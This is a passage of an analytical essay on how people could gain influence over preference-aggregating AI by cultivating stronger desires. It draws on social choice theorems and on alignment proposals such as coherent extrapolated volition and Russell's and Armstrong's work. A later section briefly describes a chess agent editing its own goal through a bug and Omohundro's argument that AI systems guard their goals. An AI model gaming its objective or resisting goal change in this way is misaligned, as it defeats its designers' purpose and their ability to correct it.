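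The equivalence also applies to rules that ignore preference strength. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) gives an example with two voters and three candidates, x, y and z. Candidate x holds the job and keeps it unless both voters name the same favourite. The first voter ranks the candidates y, x, z, and the second ranks them z, y, x. If both vote honestly, x stays. If the second voter claims to like y best, y gets the job, and that voter prefers y to x.

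An accurate reader would reject the claim. But the second voter could dwell on y's good qualities for a few months until y really was their favourite. Candidate y would then get the job, which would please the voter's earlier self, even though nobody had come to want anything more intensely than other people do.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Cultivating a desire can have the same effect as misreporting one, so the known limits on strategyproof rules apply here too. The most famous is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that use each person's ranking of the options to pick a single winner, without any element of chance. The rule must accept every possible ranking, and at least three options must be able to win. Any such rule either has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among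 the possible winners, or lets somebody gain by misreporting in at least one situation.

If people could come to have any ranking, every rule of this kind without a dictator would therefore reward cultivation in some situation. A vote between Ines and Tomas is an exception only because it has two possible outcomes. If the residents were choosing among a studio, a gym and a nursery, some of them might gain by changing which one they liked best.

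*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that when there are three options, a random voter who misreports at random has a non-negligible chance of gaining under any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners.

People can't give themselves any ranking they like, but the theorem can still hold when they can make only small changes. Suppose people can only swap two adjacent options in their ranking, in either direction, and that under some rule no such swap ever benefits the person who makes it. If someone who ranks x just above y swaps them and the outcome changes, it must change from x to y. Any other change would benefit either this person or somebody making the opposite swap.

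A person can move from a ranking P to any other ranking through a series of these swaps, without swapping the same pair twice. If a rule is safe from every small swap, each change in the outcome along the way is to an option lower in P, so the whole series cannot bring a gain as judged by P. The rule is therefore safe from every change of ranking, and by the theorem it has a dictator or at most two possible winners.

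This argument works only if every ranking is a possible starting point, and designers may know that many rankings never occur. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, propose having a computer design a rule for the particular preferences that people in a given setting might have. They note that this can avoid the impossibility results, because the rule doesn't have to work for other preferences. Cultivation makes their approach riskier. If no resident could honestly rank the gym first, the system can reject a report that does so as a mistake or a lie, but it can't once a resident has actually come to like the gym best. The designers would have to allow for every preference people could acquire, as well as the ones they have.

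Giving everyone an AI delegate would not avoid the theorem either. Conitzer and Sandholm describe an interface that takes a person's true preferences and then plays as strategically as possible on that person's behalf, so the person has no reason to lie to it. If each delegate had a best move whatever the other delegates did, Ines would gain nothing by changing her desires, since her delegate would only switch to a move that was already available and was no better by her old standards. But Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that only a trivial game can guarantee every player such a move, whatever the players want.

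A separate theorem applies to rules that use preference strength. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) consider people who each assign every option a utility between 0 and 1, without knowing for certain what the others want. No money changes hands. A rule is efficient if no other rule would raise somebody's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. They prove that every efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and that an efficient rule can give everyone a reason to be honest only if it has a dictator.

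Their proof describes a lie that can help anyone whose weight is above zero but no more than half the total. That person reports a utility of 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite, without changing the utilities they report for the options in between. This never hurts them, whatever the others report, and on average it helps when the others are honest. To get the same result if their desires were read accurately, the person would have to change those desires until their real utilities for the two options were 1 and 0. They wouldn't need to know what the others wanted.

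When there are only two options, any rule that uses strength of desire gives people a reason to change it. Suppose Ines would be more likely to get the studio if she wanted it at 9 than at 6. If she wants it at 6, she has a reason to want it more. If a stronger desire made her less likely to get it, she would have a reason to want it less when she wants it at 9. The only way to remove both reasons is to give her the same chance at either strength. Kikuchi and Koriyama's earlier *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) describes the general conflict between honesty, which requires a rule to ignore changes in strength that leave people's preferences between gambles the same, and efficiency, which requires it to respond to them.

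This argument has a gap, because Ines might not know what the others want. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) studies a homeowners' association voting on whether to undertake a project. If members must decide what to report before they know the others' preferences, honesty requires only that strength make no difference to a member's chances on average, so it can still matter in particular cases. The paper shows that with three or more members, such a rule sometimes produces more welfare than any rule that ignores strength. By the equivalence, it would also protect against people who cultivated desires without knowing what the others wanted, but it might not protect against someone who did know.

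Another way out is to use chance. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery over simple rules, in each of which either only one person's ranking has any influence or only two fixed options can win. One example is to draw one resident's ballot from a hat and give that person their first choice. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) points out that this throws away all information about how much people care. If Ines spent a year coming to want the studio more, her ballot would be no more likely to be drawn.

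### Where cultivating a desire differs from lying about one

Reporting a false value of a takes a few seconds, but Ines spent a year changing and gave up the choir and chess. In the two-person example, her earlier self gains only about 0.19 (0.89 − 0.71) from getting four fifths of the week. If she loses more than that over the year, measured in the same units, she would do better to stay as she is. The proof left out such losses. When they are included, a strategyproof rule still doesn't reward cultivation, but a rule that people could exploit by lying may not reward it either.

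Ines can also gain only so much by strengthening her desire. A liar could report an a of 1,000 and get almost the whole week, but if a year of practice raises Ines's a only from 1 to 1.2, an accurate reader following the sum rule gives her 59% of it.

A liar can change her report as soon as the rule changes. Suppose Ines doubles her a under the sum rule and gets four fifths of the studio hours, and then the building switches to a levelling rule. If she had only lied, she could now report an a of ½ and keep her hours. If her desire has really changed, the aggregator cuts her share to a fifth, and she may not be able to return to her old desire. She also carries the new desire into every other decision that an accurate reader makes for her, including those where it works against her.

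On the other hand, nobody can expose a cultivated desire as false. The tax that kept people honest in the brain-scanning experiment would not deter Ines, because her report would match her scan. Tomas could still object to how she acquired the desire, but he would need evidence about her past rather than her current desires.

Most importantly, people can be satisfied or frustrated only by desires they actually have. The table below gives Ines's and Tomas's actual welfare when she gets four fifths of the week by lying about her desires and when she gets it by changing them.

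| How Ines gets four fifths of the week | Ines's actual welfare | Tomas's actual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule: she claims a = 2 but still has a = 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Sum rule: she really has a = 2 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Levelling rule: she claims a = ½ but still has a = 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Levelling rule: she really has a = ½ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When they split the week equally at the start, each had a utility of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Under the sum rule, Ines's lie lowers the real total to 1.34, so the aggregator fails to maximise total utility. If she really changes her desires, the total rises to 2.24. That change serves the aggregator's goal, so it might even encourage it.

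Under the levelling rule, Ines's lie leaves her twice as well off as Tomas, an inequality the rule is meant to prevent. If she really changes her desires, they end up equal, but both are worse off than before. Going back to the half-and-half split wouldn't help, because it would now leave Ines at 0.35 and Tomas at 0.71.

Tomas drops from half the week to a fifth, and from 0.71 to 0.45, whether she lies about her desires or changes them, and whichever of the two rules she exploits.

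## Which proposals for aligning AI with many people would reward it?

Proposals for aligning AI with many people are vaguer than the formula that divided up the studio. They differ on whether the strength of a desire counts, and on how and when the AI would measure it. Whether Ines would gain anything from her year of painting depends on those details.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky suggested that it might use a complete readout of each person's brain. It would then come close to reading desires accurately, though it would read the desires people would have under those conditions rather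 than the ones they have today.

In the paper, stronger preferences count for more, so a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. A preference is muddled when it contradicts itself, for example when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Ines could therefore give her preference more weight by feeling it more strongly or by getting rid of her mixed feelings.

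Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific thing. Under that rule, Ines would do better to cultivate a hatred of woodwork on the top floor than a love of painting there.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they described a pleasant world to live in, but that they belonged in the AI's starting procedure only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to revise. He left both the rules and his later view in the paper, so it doesn't settle whether the strength of a desire would count.

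Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the idea that a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones. It refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an imaginary parliament whose members each have limited influence and can use much of it on the decision they care about most. A small minority that strongly opposed hurting animals could then prevent it, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them.

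Under a limited budget, each desire counts relative to the person's other desires, so Ines would gain by ceasing to care about other things. But she would also lose her say on those things, which wouldn't happen under the sum rule.

One version of the parliament rewards something much worse, which is wanting other people to suffer. In Bostrom's original proposal, the members bargain knowing that each might otherwise become dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg objected to this, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital's account in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, a random dictator is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than having no future, so they would concede nearly everything to avoid it.

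According to the note, the 1% must really want this and not just threaten it as a tactic. An accurate reader of people's desires would see through a threat but would have to take real malice seriously, as the other fisher did with real spite. Few people could make themselves that malicious, but the bargaining rule would reward anyone who did. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator.

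Coherent extrapolated volition probably wouldn't cover Ines's studio anyway. Yudkowsky expected people to choose a few background rules for the world rather than have the AI arrange every detail of their lives. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a runaway AI from killing everyone but leave pizza toppings alone, because people don't agree about toppings. Cultivating stronger desires most obviously helps people who are competing for private goods, and this proposal would mostly leave those goods alone.

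The AI would start from the people alive when it was switched on, so anyone who knew the date could strengthen their desires beforehand. Yudkowsky wanted his personal choices to play some part in the result, but not in any way that "would tempt me to manipulate my extrapolated vote". Extrapolation might itself remove a desire that Ines had cultivated, depending on how the AI treats the desire's history.

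### Russell's and Armstrong's proposals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from the desires people have now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

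Russell models this as a game in which the person knows what she wants and the machine, which doesn't, tries to get it for her. She may change how she acts in order to teach it. This is harmless when the machine serves only her, because she has no reason to mislead it. But when it serves two people who want the same room, each has a reason to exaggerate how much she wants the room.

He leaves open how a machine should decide between people, and lists comparing their preferences as one of the unsolved problems. A machine can't maximise the realisation of conflicting preferences without weighing them somehow, so the strength of a preference would probably count, but nobody has chosen a scale for measuring it yet.

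The machine infers people's desires from their behaviour, so it doesn't read them accurately. Ines could skip choir and buy easels for show, or she could really change her desires and act on them. The machine keeps learning for as long as it runs, so she wouldn't have to guess when it would measure her desires. She could watch how it responded and adjust.

Russell's list of unsolved problems also includes positional goods, which people value partly because others don't have them. Suppose the studio is still worth 6 to Ines and an empty studio 0, but she comes to resent Tomas so much that seeing him in it is worth −3. She now prefers having the studio herself to his having it by 9, which is more than his 7, although her desire to paint hasn't grown. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers giving less weight to motives such as envy. A machine that ignored Ines's envy would count her preference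 as 6 again, but it would still give full weight to the stronger preference of an Ines who had really come to love painting.

Russell's main worry about changing preferences is that machines might change people to make them easier to satisfy. Ines instead makes herself harder to satisfy, and a machine could reward her for it even if it isn't trying to change her preferences.

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. He had proved this with a co-author. He therefore looks for preferences in the small mental models that people use when they think about a choice, such as seeing a film with or without a friend.

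The AI would put each of a person's preferences on a common scale, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the average one. It would then weight each preference by how strongly the person feels it and combine them into one utility function. A mild wish to see a film with a friend would count less than an overwhelming desire for chocolate.

Armstrong's AI would also consider what people want to want, and would raise or lower the weights of their other preferences to match. Ines has spent a year wanting to want the studio more, so the AI might give her desire a lot of extra weight on top of its new strength. Tomas has never thought about how much he ought to want to do woodwork, so he would get no such bonus.

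The AI would assess each person's views at one time or over a short period, using brief hypothetical questions chosen to change those views as little as possible. This keeps the AI from shaping the answers, but Ines could still strengthen her desires before the AI questioned her.

All this produces a utility function for one person. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong describes an obvious way to combine different people's functions, which is to weight each by some measure of how intense that person's preferences are, add them up and maximise the total. Under this method, Ines would gain influence over every decision if she learned to feel everything twice as strongly.

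Armstrong didn't endorse this method. He worried about preferences over how other people live, and suggested removing either all such preferences or only those for others to be harmed. He admitted that the harmful ones are hard to separate out, since wanting higher status is close to wanting others to have lower status. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he left combining different people's preferences out of his programme and predicted a lot of fighting over how much weight each person would get. If stronger preferences got more weight, people could compete for it by strengthening their own desires.

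### What training on comparisons lets through

Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train AI models on pairs of outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report. Under that rule, an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins.

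Suppose five residents are choosing among a studio, a gym, a nursery and a bicycle store. Three of them rank the options gym, studio, nursery, bicycles. Ines and one other resident rank them studio, gym, nursery, bicycles. The gym wins with 13 points to the studio's 12.

If Ines came to want the studio a hundred times as much, its score would not change, because she already ranks it first. But if she came to dislike the gym so much that she really preferred even the bicycle store to it, the gym would drop to 11 points and the studio would win.

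The strength of a preference can still affect the result because people choose inconsistently. Developers usually assume that people sometimes pick the option they like less, and do so less often when their preference is stronger. In the standard model, someone who prefers the studio to the gym with strength *d* picks the studio with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is measured relative to how noisy that person's choices are. That is 73% of the time at a strength of 1, 88% at 2, and 98% at 4.

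If 100 residents compare only the studio and the gym, and 60 prefer the gym and 40 the studio, all with a strength of 1, the gym wins about 55% of the comparisons. If the 40 double the strength of their desire, the studio wins about 51%. But if only 30 prefer the studio and 70 the gym, the 30 can't win by strengthening their desire, because the studio would win just under 49% of the comparisons even if they picked it every time. Under the sum rule, they would win once their strength passed about 2.3.

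In social choice theory, the study of ways to combine preferences, distortion is how far welfare can fall below the best achievable level when a rule has only limited information about how strong those preferences are. The 1/k limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved for strategyproof training describes a similar worst-case loss. Distortion is usually a reason to want more information about strength, but limited information has an advantage here, because a method that can barely detect how much the 30 care gives them little reason to care more.

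Ines would gain even less from today's methods than these examples suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers typically ask labellers whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they want for themselves. A labeller's longing for a studio has little effect on those answers. It would matter more if developers asked ordinary users what they would enjoy, and asked the same users again for each new model.

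### Dr Evil's trillion copies

People might also gain weight by increasing their numbers. In 2010 the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined a race in 2045 between a Dr Evil and the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called. The institute will switch on an AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition in a week. Dr Evil can scan brains and run them on computers, but far too slowly to build a rival AI in time.

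Then he realises that the institute's AI will give every human equal weight, and that a scanned human surely counts as human. A trillion copies of himself would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred, but a trillion identical copies compress to little more than the size of one, so he makes them. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. The archive still just fits in his storage.

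One reader replied that the fault lay with the universe, not the AI, because once most conscious beings are copies of Dr Evil, he has become a utility monster and giving him what he wants really is that important. Another answered that letting him make the copies was bad in the first place, since it would leave everyone else who already existed worse off. The same disagreement arises over Ines. Giving her the studio produces the most utility if the choice is judged after her year of painting, but Tomas can object to judging it then.

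To fix the problem, readers suggested that the AI count near-identical minds as little more than one person, or count only the people alive at some earlier date. Dai replied that any cutoff date favours the groups that grew fastest before it, and asked why Dr Evil's growth was less legitimate than theirs. He took the story as evidence that satisfying everyone's preferences might be the wrong goal.

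Copying works under more rules than strengthening a desire does. The table uses the shared studio example again. Each person's utility is the square root of their share of the week, and Ines and Tomas start with half the week each.

| Rule | Ines doubles what she gets from any share | Ines makes one copy of herself |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | She gets 80% | She and her copy get 67% between them |
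| Levelling rule | She gets 20% | She and her copy get 67% between them |
| One vote each | She still has one vote | She and her copy have two votes |

But each Ines ends up with only a third of the week, which is less than she had before. Copying helps most for someone like Dr Evil, who wants the whole world to be a certain way and doesn't mind which copy of him enjoys it. Dai had earlier suggested a way for selfish people to benefit too. If one of three people sharing a pie splits in two, each copy gets a quarter, and the copies can then merge into one person with half the pie.

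Designers can also count copies, at least in principle, and decide how many votes they deserve, but strengthening a desire creates no copies to count. A digital mind might gain weight through both copies and stronger desires, since *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some digital minds could be what Nozick called utility monsters. Under the sum rule, a thousand minds that each wanted something a thousand times as strongly as Tomas would outweigh him a million to one.

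### Not aggregating at all

The main technical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem by Harsanyi. It assumes that the AI and all the people it serves make consistent choices between gambles and share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

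Fixed weights don't protect against cultivation. If Ines's utility for the studio rises from 6 to 9 and her weight stays the same, her influence grows by half. To cancel that, designers would have to rescale her utilities, and the theorem doesn't specify how.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as a goal for AI. They argue that people's preferences are often incomparable, that no single system could compute the best plan for everybody, and that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. They propose many AI systems instead, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. This approach is contractualist, meaning it bases standards on what people could fairly agree to.

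The building's residents might agree that the studio changes hands every January. An AI following that rule wouldn't need to know what anyone wants, so Ines would get the room at the same time whether or not she spent the year painting.

Desires matter again when people choose the rule. If the residents bargain, someone who is genuinely less bothered than the others by failing to reach an agreement can hold out for better terms. If a rule must be one that nobody can reasonably reject, a person who would suffer more under it may have a better case for rejecting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when negotiations fail or require too many resources, an AI could follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. To work out those norms, it would have to examine people's preferences again.

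As an alternative to simple adding, they also mention giving all the weight to whoever most strongly dislikes an option, at least for judgements about harm. This would strongly reward cultivating an aversion, because the aversion would only have to be stronger than any other person's, whereas under the sum rule it has to outweigh everyone else's combined.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good AI assistant should leave room for people to change their values voluntarily, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. They don't treat such deliberate changes of desire as cheating. Such an assistant might well help Ines with her year of painting. That would be kind if the studio changed hands every January, but if it went to whoever wanted it most, the assistant would be helping her win it over Tomas.

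### From most to least exposed

The order below ranks the proposals mainly by how much one person can gain by strengthening a desire, assuming that people know how the system works and have time to prepare. It covers only cultivation. A ranking by exposure to copying would put coherent extrapolated volition much nearer the top, because it gives every living person equal weight.

| Approach | Does strength count? | What the AI reads | When |
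|---|---|---|---|
| Following the strongest objection | Yes, and the strongest one decides | Whatever the designers choose | At each decision |
| Armstrong's programme, with people weighted by intensity | Yes, both within and between people | Mental models and felt strength | Once, over a short period |
| Russell's machines | Probably, on a scale still to be chosen | Behaviour | Continuously |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Probably, and more for objections | Predicted wishes, perhaps from brain scans | At the start, with possible later revisions |
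| Training on comparisons | A little, up to a ceiling | Choices between pairs of outputs | Whenever developers collect comparisons |
| Negotiated standards | Only while people settle the standards | Often nothing | During negotiation |

Armstrong's programme ranks above Russell's because its weighted sum would reward stronger desires directly, while Russell hasn't said how his machines would compare people. The order could easily reverse if Armstrong's AI read everyone once and without warning, because Ines would have no time to prepare, whereas Russell's machines would still be learning from her the following January.

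## Would it pay a person to do this?

Ines has different desires when she plans her year than when she lives with the result, so whether the year was worth it can depend on which desires we use to judge it.

### The earlier self chooses, and the later self lives with it

Suppose the building shares out the studio by the levelling rule, and Ines changes her desires so that any amount of studio time satisfies her half as much. The aggregator then raises her share from half the week to four fifths. Judged by her original desires, the change is a success, because the value of her share rises from 0.71 to 0.89. But she now has the new desires, and by those her larger share is worth only 0.45, so she is less content than before despite having more hours.

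She wouldn't want to give up the extra hours, because that would leave her even less content. If she regrets anything, it is that she became so hard to please.

Suppose she had doubled the satisfaction she gets from studio time. The levelling rule would have cut her share to a fifth of the week, which is worth 0.45 by her original desires and 0.89 by her new ones. Becoming harder to please would therefore serve her original desires better, though becoming easier to please would leave her more content.

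Which standard makes sense depends on why she wanted the studio. If she wanted to enjoy painting there, she will never get the enjoyment of 0.89 that her earlier self was aiming for, because by the time she gets the hours she no longer enjoys them that much. If she wanted to finish a mural for the local hospital, the extra hours help her finish it whether she enjoys them or not.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same problem in artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. A "hedonistic" agent, in the paper's terms, judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. The paper proves that this agent's best plan is to adopt a goal that gives every situation the top score. For example, an agent told to win at chess finds a bug that lets it edit its own goal. It makes itself perfectly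 satisfied with everything and has no further reason to play well.

A "realistic" agent predicts how it would behave after a change and judges the result by its current goals. The realistic chess player leaves the bug alone, because a version of itself that was satisfied with everything would win fewer games.

People are usually a mixture of the two. Ines cares about what she will achieve, which under the levelling rule gives her a reason to become harder to please, but she also cares about how she will feel, which gives her a reason not to.

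Under the sum rule, the two standards can agree. If Ines doubles what she gets from studio time, she gets four fifths of the week, which is worth 0.89 by her original desires and 1.79 by her new ones. Both are better than the 0.71 she started with.

### Why an expensive taste looks like a bad choice

The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote that people might have all kinds of reasons for acquiring an expensive taste, but Kaplow notes that he didn't describe any.

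The debate is about tastes that leave a person needing more resources to reach the same welfare. A taste for costly things doesn't always do that. Someone who learns to love opera spends more on an evening out but also enjoys it more, which is an obvious reason to acquire the taste. In Kaplow's example, one person likes a good that costs $5 and another likes one that costs $10. If the second good brings twice the benefit, the two people are equally well off on equal incomes, so the taste for the $10 good isn't expensive in the relevant sense.

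A taste that is expensive in that sense makes its holder worse off on any given income, which is why Kaplow calls choosing one irrational on its face. Compensation does little to change this. If a government makes up only part of the loss, people who care about their own welfare still do better with inexpensive tastes. They become indifferent only if the government fully equalizes welfare, because it then makes up the whole loss.

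In a small group, even full compensation leaves the person worse off, because the compensation comes out of a fixed stock that everyone shares. When Ines halves what she gets from studio time, equalizing welfare leaves her and Tomas with 0.45 each, down from 0.71. If she shares the studio with 99 others and does the same, everyone's welfare falls by about 1.5%, including hers. With a million people, the fall is too small to notice, which gives Kaplow's indifference again. She doesn't gain in a group of any size, as long as we measure what she gets by her new desires.

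Under the sum rule, a person loses twice from such a taste if it also lowers what they gain from each extra unit of resources. If Ines got half as much from studio time, she would fall from 0.71 to 0.35 even if she kept half the week. The aggregator would then cut her share to a fifth of the week, because the hours it took away would do more good elsewhere, leaving her at 0.22. Kaplow concludes that a utilitarian regime gives people a reason to develop inexpensive tastes, and notes that everyone's well-being would rise if everyone did.

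That conclusion assumes that someone with an expensive taste gains less from each extra unit, which isn't true of Ines if she has learned to be miserable without the studio. The sum rule then gives her four fifths of the week. By her new desires that is worth 0.79, slightly more than the 0.71 she had before.

People may still acquire a taste that doesn't benefit them, whether on a whim, by mistake or out of perversity. Dworkin listed these motives but set them aside, supposing that his character Louis was trying to make his life better. People may also be careless, since Kaplow compares compensation to insurance, which tends to make people take fewer precautions. A person who knew that an aggregator would compensate them for an expensive taste might take less care to avoid one, even if they didn't seek one out.

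So an aggregator following a levelling rule is fairly safe from people who want to be content, but less safe from people who would accept being less content to bring about something they want.

### Strengthening a desire one already has

Ines already wanted the studio, and her year of painting made her want it more. Her later self will use the hours much as her earlier self would have. Someone who swaps a taste for beer for a taste for champagne, by contrast, ends up wanting something different.

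The voter who came to prefer candidate *y* so that *y* would beat *x* originally favoured *z*. At the next election, the later self may campaign for *y* against *z*, which the earlier self would have hated. Strengthening a desire makes the later self pursue the same aim too hard, but changing its direction, as this voter did, gives the later self different aims.

A person can strengthen a desire too much, because the stronger desire also affects choices that have nothing to do with the aggregator. A simple model, which is not from the literature, shows the size of the loss. Suppose Ines also divides her free evenings between painting at home and singing in the choir. Her evenings are worth √p + √(1 − p), where *p* is the fraction she spends painting. At the start she cares about both equally, so she splits her evenings evenly. If her desire to paint becomes *a* times as strong, she spends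 a²/(1 + a²) of her evenings painting, which is the same as her share of the studio under the sum rule. All values in the table are based on her original desires.

| Strength of her desire to paint | Studio share | Worth of studio time | Worth of evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 1.1 | 55% | 0.74 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
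| 7 | 98% | 0.99 | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 2.09 |

Judged by her original desires, she does best if she doubles the strength of the desire and stops there. At seven times its original strength, she loses as much from missing choir as she gains in the studio, and beyond that she would have been better off leaving her desires alone.

Ines loses almost nothing by strengthening her desire by a tenth. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives the general reason. When people have already made the choice they think best, they lose very little by moving slightly away from it, just as a small step from the flat top of a hill barely takes you downhill. Other people's response to a changed desire has no such flat spot, except by coincidence. In the table, Ines loses a lot at home if her desire becomes ten times as strong, but strengthening it by a tenth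 gains her about twenty times as much in the studio as it loses her in the evenings.

The result covers choices that people can adjust by small amounts, so it fits a studio that Ines and Tomas share by the hour. It fits less well if one of them gets the whole room. In that case, if the strength of Tomas's desire is 7, Ines gains nothing by raising hers from 6 to 6.5, because she has to pass 7 to get the room.

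Ines could strengthen all her desires in the same proportion, so that she still split her evenings as before and didn't neglect choir. But that would gain her nothing if the system measures each desire against her others. To win the studio, she would then have to strengthen one desire relative to the rest, which would also keep her from choir.

Ines could easily forget about choir when planning. Everitt and colleagues describe a third kind of agent, which they call ignorant, that judges the future by its current goals but fails to foresee that its changed self will make different choices. It sees no harm in changing itself and may do so by accident. Ines would be making this mistake if she counted the extra studio hours but overlooked what would happen to her evenings.

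### Desires as commitments

Negotiators have long known that changing one's real incentives can help. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he won't go above $16,000. Because a bluff might fail, Schelling suggests that the buyer "make it true" that he won't pay more.

The buyer has two ways to do it. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would really be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing, because he would be paying less for a house he values less. If Ines made herself harder to please, she is in the same position, judged by her later standards.

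The other way is for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller accepts, the buyer never pays the forfeit and gets a house worth $20,000 to him for $16,000.

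A desire that hurts only when it goes unmet works like that bet. In the version of the story where one person gets the whole studio, Tomas's preference for it has a strength of 7. Ines could cultivate a desire that keeps her at 6 with the studio but drops her to −3 without it, which makes her preference strength 9. If she wins, she is as happy with the studio as she would have been before. If she loses, she is at −3 instead of 0. Leaving aside the burden of the year itself, the gamble is worth taking if her chance of winning is better than one in three.

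She would do better to reach 9 by learning to enjoy the studio more, because then losing leaves her at 0. But this may be slower or harder than the other way, which someone confident of winning has little reason to avoid.

Schelling's buyer wins if he commits first, because the seller then has to decide whether to give in. If the seller has already sworn not to go below $19,000, there is no sale. Committing first gives no such advantage with an aggregator, which compares desires on the day it measures them and favors whoever has the stronger desire that day. A person who moves early only shows the others how strong their desires need to be. There is no stalemate if Tomas also learns to suffer without the studio, because if he reaches 10, he gets it and Ines is left at −3.

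Commitments can also help other people. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that people have because those tastes bind them to actions they would later want to avoid. A blush can give away a lie, but being known to blush helps when others have to decide whether to trust you. The blusher and the people who trust her both benefit, whereas when Ines wants the studio more, she gets hours that Tomas loses.

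All of these advantages depend on other people being able to see the change. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, and in those models, simply pursuing one's own payoff is stable. In their own example, two players over- or underrate the return on their efforts, and these biases persist even though each player sees the other's bias only through random noise. An AI could therefore still reward people for changing their desires if it read those desires somewhat inaccurately, but not if it couldn't read them at all.

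Heifetz and colleagues also show that in almost every game, people can gain by hiring a delegate whose desires differ from their own. For instance, a timid seller can hire a stubborn agent. But an accurate reader examines Ines's desires and ignores her agent's, so she has to become stubborn herself.

The same logic appears in work on AI agents. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change, since a system with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. But he allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let its rivals inspect it so that they would be afraid to attack.

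Omohundro's exception can hold despite Everitt and colleagues' proof that realistic agents, which judge everything by their current goals, make no harmful changes to those goals. The proof assumes that what happens next in the world depends on an agent's outward actions and not on changes inside it. An accurate reader breaks that assumption because it acts on what it finds inside people. Ines has to change her desires to get the extra hours, because behaving as if she had new ones wouldn't work. So even someone who judges everything by her present desires can have good reason to change them.

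### People with a cause

People who want something for its own sake have the clearest motive to strengthen their desires. Suppose a town of 10,000 has to choose between keeping a wood and building a car park. A woman who loves the wood wants it to survive whether or not she ever walks there again. If she makes herself care about it more, and the town keeps it, she gets what she wanted before she changed her desires. She might think that worth some distress.

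She may also have less to lose. In the model of Ines's evenings, the loss came from neglecting choir, and a person with no competing interest would lose nothing. People whose lives already revolve around a desire lose the least by strengthening it, so a rule that rewards doing so tends to favour single-minded people.

Individuals lack leverage, at least under the sum rule. Suppose 9,000 people want the car park at a strength of 1, and 1,000 want the wood at a strength of 6. The car park wins by 9,000 to 6,000. One of the wood's defenders could reverse that alone only by wanting it more than 500 times as much as she does now. If all 1,000 raised their strength to 10, they would win by 10,000 to 9,000. But each of them could reason that her own contribution makes no difference, and leave the work to the others.

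A movement could solve that problem by doing the work together. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that the officials could not settle for less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. He suggests they do this to show the employer that they no longer control the members' determination. Defenders of the wood could hold meetings and lead walks there for a similar reason, with the AI in the employer's place. Their meetings might look the same as those of a movement that had never heard of the AI.

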